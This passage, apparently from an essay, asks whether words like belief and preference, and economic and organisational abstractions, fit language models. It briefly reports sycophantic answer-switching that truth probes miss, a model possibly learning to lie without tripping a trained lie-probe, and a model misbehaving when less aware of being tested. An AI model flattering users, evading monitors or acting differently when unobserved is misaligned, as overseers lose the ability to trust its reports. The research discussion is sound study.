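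The probes failed to detect sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding that the user was an expert who believed a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies. Some of the switches may not have been lies, since it is often sensible to change your mind when an expert disagrees with you. But a monitor for flattery is not much use if it can't distinguish flattery from a sincere change of mind.

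When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of example, including sycophancy, it worked on all of them. This shows that a general direction exists, but finding it required examples of the lies that the other probes missed. The model also doesn't seem to rely on this direction to answer questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along directions specific to one subject raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small. Folk psychology uses beliefs to explain what people say, so if we can read a belief in a direction that has little effect on what the model says, that direction doesn't play the same explanatory role.

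### Do models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the most influential evidence about desires in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

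They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because the choices vary, the utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

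This formula fitted better as models became more capable. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Linear probes predicted the utilities from the activations, and were more accurate in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

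Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the researchers note that the model might deny this preference if asked directly. This counts in favour of the method, because it can reveal preferences that the model would not report.

However, combining the two orders can hide the effect of order. A model that always picked whichever option came first would appear indifferent between all of them. The averages can therefore be orderly even when the single answer a user gets depends heavily on how the question is laid out.

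### One ranking or several?

Earlier studies showed that the order of the options, the wording of the question and the labels can change what a model chooses. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, checked whether these effects explain the inconsistencies in models' preferences. They gave seven open models every pair from sets of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. Significant inconsistencies remained even when they held the wording and order fixed.

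One set came from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The model gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Voters can produce the same kind of cycle even if each voter is consistent. In many cases, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the Moral Machine questions, the estimated number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

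Not all of these rankings should be read as sets of values. The method found 4.9 rankings in OLMo 3 7B for the question of which of two American cities has more people, but this doesn't mean the model has five opinions about what a large population is. The main test for inconsistency also assumes that every item is equally noisy. A single ranking can fail the test if some outcomes are noisier than others, as the formula used by Mazeika and colleagues allows. But a single ranking still can't produce a real cycle like the one with the athlete.

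Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. Anyone who prefers a new park to a new library should also prefer a better park to the same library, so a model passed on a given outcome and alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

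| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. But the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence doesn't simply grow with size, contrary to what the earlier study suggested. Time to reason helped every model. Perhaps a model without it answers from a rough impression of each option, and compares them more finely only when it can write out the reasons.

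### Preferring something without working for it

People usually put effort into getting what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do too. They measured the preferences of seven models over countries, religions, animal species and policies, and could predict 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

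| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better work when told to, but they did no better for an outcome they preferred than for one they had ranked low. The harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so what a model reads about consequences can affect its effort. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, which may be why these affected the work and the models' own rankings didn't. They also cite a study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A ranking from forced choices may therefore be a good guide to a model's other choices and judgements but a poor guide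 to what it will work towards.

### Why the words fit people better

Human preferences are inconsistent too. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under it. People also tend to discount the future in a way that can make them reverse their plans as a reward gets closer, and Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern of discounting in GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later. If people have preferences despite these inconsistencies, inconsistency alone is no reason to deny that models have them.

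Folk psychology remains useful despite these inconsistencies, partly because people have similar brains and bodies. You can often predict when a friend will be unreasonable by imagining being tired, hungry or frightened yourself. It is harder to imagine making a language model's errors. The early-layer probes, for example, reversed true and false when a statement contained the word "not", an error nobody would expect from a person who knows that Paris is in France.

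A person also has one body and one continuing life. Someone who promises on Monday to help you move house will remember it on Saturday, and will lose your trust if they don't come. This gives people a reason to keep their beliefs and plans consistent, and gives others time to notice when they don't. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, usually with no memory in one of what was said in the others, and it can play many characters. As the work on persona and emotion directions showed, a state inside the model may belong to whichever character is speaking. The question "What does it want?" may then have one answer for the assistant and another for a villain in a story the assistant is writing, but no answer for the network as a whole.

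Words like "wants" and "believes" developed over thousands of years to describe people. When people want something, they usually also choose it, work for it, think about it and feel disappointed without it, so one word can cover all of these. If you learn that a friend chose a job in Madrid over one in Oslo, you can guess that she will work hard to keep it. In models, however, Zhou and Ackerman found choice without effort, and Ying and colleagues found a truth direction that can be read but does not help the model answer correctly. Someone who says that a model "wants" or "believes" something because it shows one of these signs will expect the others to follow, but at present each has to be tested separately.

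## How do abstractions for organisations and markets compare?

A journalist can report that a company has decided to close a factory, or that the price of wheat has risen, without knowing what each of the thousands of people involved did. Like a large neural network, a company or a market has more parts and interactions than anyone could follow. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades why short descriptions like the journalist's work and when they fail. They rarely had neural networks in mind, so most comparisons between their findings and these networks are inferences.

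### A building with thin partitions

Researchers who looked for modules in neural networks borrowed the idea of near-decomposability from the economist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained it with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will even out within hours, but differences between rooms will take days to even out.

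Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. The cubicles in the first room start at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in the second at 14 and 8. Each hour, the temperature difference between the cubicles in each room halves, while the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks by 1%.

| Time | Difference within the first room | Difference within the second room | Difference between the rooms' averages |
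|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 hours | 0.01 | 0.006 | 12.7 |
| 300 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

After ten hours, one thermometer in each room is enough to predict everything that follows. The same would be true with 100 cubicles in each room, so two numbers could replace 200.

In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, it depends on the other parts only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. Ando and Simon (1961) showed mathematically in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that a system with weak links between groups of variables behaves approximately like a set of separate groups plus a small system with one variable for each group. Courtois (1975) showed in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* that the accuracy of this approximation depends on the strongest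 link between groups and on certain properties of the groups themselves, so the strength of the links partly indicates how far to trust the approximation.

Simon thought that departments in an organisation work much like the rooms. Two people in the same department usually deal with each other more than with people elsewhere, partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Similarly, the price of a commodity depends mostly on a few other commodities and on aggregates such as the general price level. He noted that consumer spending is a large exception because it has strong links to most industries.

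Simon also suggested why so many systems have this structure. In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches with 1,000 parts. If the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Hora completes about 90% of the units he starts, while Tempus completes about 43 watches in a million attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. He concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they can form from parts that are already stable.

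### One government, three descriptions

Knowing that an organisation has departments doesn't tell us which description of it to use. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared three descriptions of a government, using the American response to the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962:

- **Rational policy.** The government acts like one person who chooses the best way to achieve a goal. This is the intentional stance applied to a country.
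- **Organisational process.** The government's actions are the outputs of large organisations that follow established routines. The best guide to what they will do tomorrow is what they are doing today.
- **Bureaucratic politics.** The government's actions result from bargaining between officials who want different things, and the outcome may be one that nobody intended.

Allison compares this to watching a game of chess on a screen that shows only the moves. Most people would assume a single player was trying to win. After several games, though, they might suspect that separate groups were each moving their own pieces by routine, or that several players were arguing over every move.

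The first description fails badly for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. By the morning of the attack, the admiral commanding the American fleet had received a war warning. He also knew that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their code machines and that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A sensible person with this information would have sent the ships to sea, ordered air patrols and staffed the warning centre. The Navy did none of these things and kept to the previous day's routine.

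In the missile crisis, routines explain details that the rational description leaves out. Officials decided on October 4 to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA were arguing about whose pilots should fly it. When President Kennedy asked about a small, precise air strike, the Air Force told him it could guarantee no more than 90% success. Its planners had classified the missiles as mobile and assumed that only heavy bombing would work, so they had not studied a small strike in detail. Civilian experts later found that moving the missiles took six days.

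Kennedy also ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba, and published accounts reported that it had done so. Allison inferred from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded that the blockade had probably not moved. He admits that parts of his account are speculative. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviews a later edition of the book Allison developed from this work, and argues that it fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

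Even if Bernstein is right about Cuba, treating the United States as a rational agent might predict its policy towards Japan quite well over several years and still be wrong about the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Theories of nuclear deterrence that assume both sides calculate rationally have the same weakness. Allison points out that a missile crew would carry out a nuclear attack, so its probability also depends on the procedures for deciding who can launch the missiles.

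### When a majority contradicts itself

People also say that a court or a committee "believes" something. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that this is harder to make sense of than it looks. In its example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q).

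| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q".

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that works for every combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike, and treats all propositions alike, so that the same votes always give the same result, can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

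Real groups can avoid inconsistent collective judgments by giving up simple majority voting on every proposition. They can let one person decide, require such a large majority that some questions stay open, or vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. Sometimes the members' views are similar enough that majority voting gives consistent results anyway. This happens, for example, when an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other.

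A court that votes on the premises will find this defendant liable, although only one judge thinks he is. Suppose that in another court, one judge accepts both premises and two reject both. Again, one judge in three thinks the defendant is liable, but this court finds in his favour. The votes on liability are the same in both courts, so to work out the verdict we also need to know the votes on the premises and the rule for combining them. With three premises, a group can even accept a conclusion that every member rejects.

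Even so, the verdict is just as useful as an abstraction. The defendant, his bank and the bailiffs can all act on it without knowing how any judge voted. They can do so because other institutions have agreed to treat the output of the court's procedure as the court's decision.

### Eight numbers and one price

A market can summarise what people know without anyone voting. Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at 10, 8, 6 and 4. Four sellers each have one unit, which would cost them 3, 5, 7 and 9 to sell. At a price of 6.50, only the buyers with values of 10 and 8 want to buy, and only the sellers with costs of 3 and 5 want to sell, so two trades take place.

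Any price between 6 and 7 gives the same result. Below 6, at least three people want to buy and at most two want to sell, so buyers will compete and push the price up. Above 7, there are too many sellers. The total gain from the two trades is

(10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10,

and no other set of trades gives a larger one.

The buyer who values the good at 8 needs to know only the price, not that another buyer would pay 10 or that a seller has a cost of 7. Many details about individual buyers and sellers also don't affect the price. If the lowest buyer's value fell from 4 to 2, the price range and the number of trades would stay the same. But if the third buyer's value rose from 6 to 6.80, the price would have to be between 6.80 and 7.

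### Traders who choose at random

Economists usually explain such results by assuming that each trader tries to do as well as possible. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes how he and Dan Gode discovered that a much weaker assumption is enough. Sunder was teaching a course on program trading, in which six buyers and six sellers traded on computers. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and when students traded by hand, the price soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked Sunder to write one too.

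Gode and Sunder wrote a single line of code in which each seller asked for a random amount between their cost and $200, and each buyer offered a random amount between zero and the value of the good to them. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and made no attempt to profit, but they could not propose a trade that would lose them money. Prices varied more than in the human market but still moved close to the predicted range, and the traders achieved about 99% of the largest possible total gain, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result, and published it in 1993.

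The market with eight traders helps to explain this. Suppose each seller asks for a random amount between their cost and 12. A single bid from the buyer with a value of 10 will match or exceed a single offer from the seller with a cost of 3 about 27% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for the buyer with a value of 4. The most valuable trades are therefore likely to happen first, even though no trader is looking for them.

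Random traders can still make poor matches. If the buyers with values of 10, 8 and 6 trade with the sellers whose costs are 7, 3 and 5, the total gain is 24 − 15 = 9, or 90% of the maximum. In a simple model that Gode and Sunder solved mathematically, the expected share of the maximum gain fell to about 80% in the worst case, where there were unlimited traders who ideally wouldn't trade.

Other economists have disputed whether prices in these simulations converge. They have also found that the high efficiency depends on a rule that each sale cancels all remaining bids and offers, so everyone has to draw new ones. The efficiency result therefore applies to fewer markets, but its dependence on this rule supports Sunder's main point that the rules of a market can matter more than the intelligence of the traders.

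### One consumer in place of millions

An economy with many goods is much harder to describe briefly, because a change in one price affects demand for the others. Many economists have dealt with this by replacing the consumers with a single "representative individual" who makes the same choices as all of them combined. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this idea "deserves a decent burial".

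His main theoretical reason is a set of results from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu. They concern excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. Suppose every consumer is as sensible as those in economics textbooks. The total excess demand will then have three properties:

- It changes without sudden jumps as prices change.
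- Its total value is zero, because people can only buy things by giving up others of equal value.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that textbook behaviour by each consumer guarantees only these three properties of total excess demand. For any function that has them, one can invent a group of textbook consumers whose total excess demand matches it, as long as no price is too close to zero. An economy might therefore have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, or one set to which prices never return after a disturbance. The consumers as a group might also choose x when they could have had y, and later choose y when they could have had x, which no textbook consumer would do.

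A representative individual exists under special conditions, such as when everyone has identical tastes and spends a fixed share of their income on each good. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that a representative with the same kind of preferences as the population requires very restrictive assumptions. For example, people's utility would have to be linear in what they receive, so that a tenth loaf of bread was worth as much as the first. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied workers and found that a single household could reproduce the economy's overall behaviour only if its preferences were unstable or broke economists' usual assumptions.

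### When the policy changes

A short description may fit past data perfectly but fail once someone acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this is a general problem with using past data to choose economic policy, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect (the Lucas critique).

Suppose firms hire more people when prices rise faster than they expected:

extra employment = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

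If firms expect inflation of 2% and it turns out to be 4%, employment rises by 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1%. An economist who saw only inflation and employment might advise the government to aim for 4% inflation every year. But firms would come to expect 4%, and the extra employment would be 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The firms follow the same equation throughout, but the link between inflation and employment disappears because it depended on the old policy.

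Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that a new policy would not change, such as people's preferences. Kirman points out that a representative individual may not meet this requirement, because the individual's preferences may have to change with the policy. Suppose a rich person earns 80 and spends 10% of it on food, and a poor person earns 20 and spends half of it on food. Together they spend 8 + 10 = 18, the same as one person who earns 100 and spends 18% of it on food. If the government moves 20 from the rich person to the poor one, they spend 6 + 20 = 26. A representative with unchanged preferences would still spend 18, because total income is still 100.

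Even a representative agent that predicts every choice correctly can mislead people about what is good for the economy. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers the first of two situations, while both of the people it represents prefer the second.

### What keeps the higher level in place

Organisations and markets both have ways of making people's behaviour match the short description. Organisations can use written rules. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary asked the head of the Navy what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. The admiral waved the manual of Navy regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there." In a market, competition constrains people, so a seller who asks for 8 when others accept 6.50 usually won't find a buyer.

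Nobody enforces such rules inside a trained network. Training keeps whatever improves the model's outputs, even if it crosses a boundary that people would find convenient. The nearest equivalent to enforcement may come from the shared directions in Nanda's explanation of working memory. If an earlier part of a model wrote "France" along a different direction from the one later parts read, the predictions would get worse, and training would tend to correct the mismatch.

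Such pressure is weaker than a rule, because training doesn't penalise a shortcut that gives the right answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the path through Texas. Gode and Sunder's buyers, by contrast, bid at random but could never bid more than the good was worth to them.

Networks are also more stable than organisations and markets in that their weights stay the same until someone retrains them, while employees leave and traders learn. Between training runs, a description of a network has to hold for new inputs, but not for changes in the network itself.

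### Walls that move

Neural networks seem to differ most from organisations in that their parts interact less weakly. All the layers of a transformer share the residual stream, as if every employee received a copy of every memo. Simon observed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong connections over long distances, which makes physical closeness a poor guide to structure. Filan's tests did find some fairly separate groups of neurons in trained networks, but mostly in image classifiers.

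Sparse activity might make up for this. Only a small share of a language model's features are active at any one word, so most of the possible interactions don't happen there. Simon's "empty world hypothesis" is a similar idea about the world in general, that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. But a different set of features is active on the next input. When Anthropic's researchers traced circuits, they had to group features afresh for each prompt, whereas the walls in Simon's building stay fixed.

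His argument also requires that each room have time to settle. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so differences within a group of features may still affect the output. Training also differs from Hora's workshop because it adjusts all the weights a little at each step, and no part has to hold together by itself while the rest is unfinished. We therefore have less reason to expect near-decomposability in a network than in a company or an organism.

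Researchers could measure how strongly groups of features affect each other and use this to estimate the error of a short description. Courtois made such estimates for systems whose links stay the same, while the effective links between features vary from one input to another.

Simon thought that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we can manage. If so, the abstractions we know are a biased sample. We have words for hearts, departments and prices because they were simple enough for someone to notice, so the success of these abstractions is weak evidence that every complex system has similar ones.

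### Tidy wholes from untidy parts

We can't judge whether a network has a simple high-level description by looking at how simple its parts are. Three judges who are each consistent can reach inconsistent rulings by majority vote, and the combined demand of textbook consumers can follow almost any pattern. Similarly, a network in which every neuron had one clear meaning could still have behaviour that no short description captures.

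A network could have three components that respond to P and Q as the three judges do. It would output yes if the next layer counted the votes for P and for Q separately and then combined the results, but no if that layer counted the components' verdicts. A researcher who correctly read all three verdicts and took the majority would therefore be wrong about a network that used the first rule. But unlike someone studying a secretive committee, the researcher could look at the weights to find out which rule the network used.

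The random traders are the opposite case, because their individual bids are useless as a guide to the price but the market as a whole is orderly. This weakens the argument against high-level abstractions that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which doesn't by itself rule out describing the result as a sum. However, the market is orderly because its rules prevent traders from making a loss, even though their bids are otherwise random. Nobody has found an equally firm constraint on the arithmetic neurons, and the models get some sums wrong.

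A single ranking of a model's values may have the same weakness as the representative consumer. If a model switches between several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggested, one ranking fitted to all its choices would be an average, like the 18% that the representative consumer spends on food. It could predict well until a new kind of prompt made the model use one of the rankings more often, and then fail even though none of the rankings had changed.

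### New conditions

The Lucas critique applies most directly when developers retrain a model. Fine-tuning on narrow examples can shift many traits at once, so a relationship that held before training may not hold afterwards. Suppose researchers find that a model usually has a high reading along some direction when it lies, and developers then train it to keep the reading low. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to lie without using that direction, in which case the reading would no longer be a good guide to lying.

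A model with fixed weights can't adapt to a new policy as firms do, but it may behave differently if the prompt shows that conditions have changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved when researchers reduced its awareness of being tested. A description based on tests it recognised would have missed this, much as the economist's advice about inflation failed to account for the firms' expectations.

Interpretability researchers are much better placed than economists to investigate such failures. Allison had to infer the blockade's location from the reported position of one ship, and nobody can rerun the 1970s with a different central bank. A model's developer can inspect all its weights and activations, and can run it thousands of times on the same prompt, changing one thing each time. The developer can also keep the old version and compare it with the retrained one. Sunder had similar control in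 his laboratory, where he replaced the students with random traders and kept the rules the same. Interchange interventions allow the same kind of test in a network.

Economists have also found better ways to simplify than inventing a representative individual. Reiter (2009), in *Approximate and Almost-Exact Aggregation in Dynamic Stochastic Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, starts with a detailed model of many different households or firms and derives a smaller model that reproduces it with high precision. If a policy changes, economists can derive a new summary from the detailed model. A neural network's weights already provide the complete detailed model that this method needs. However, Reiter's examples assume that the economy responds linearly to changes in its aggregate variables, and large changes to a network's activations often have effects that are far from linear.
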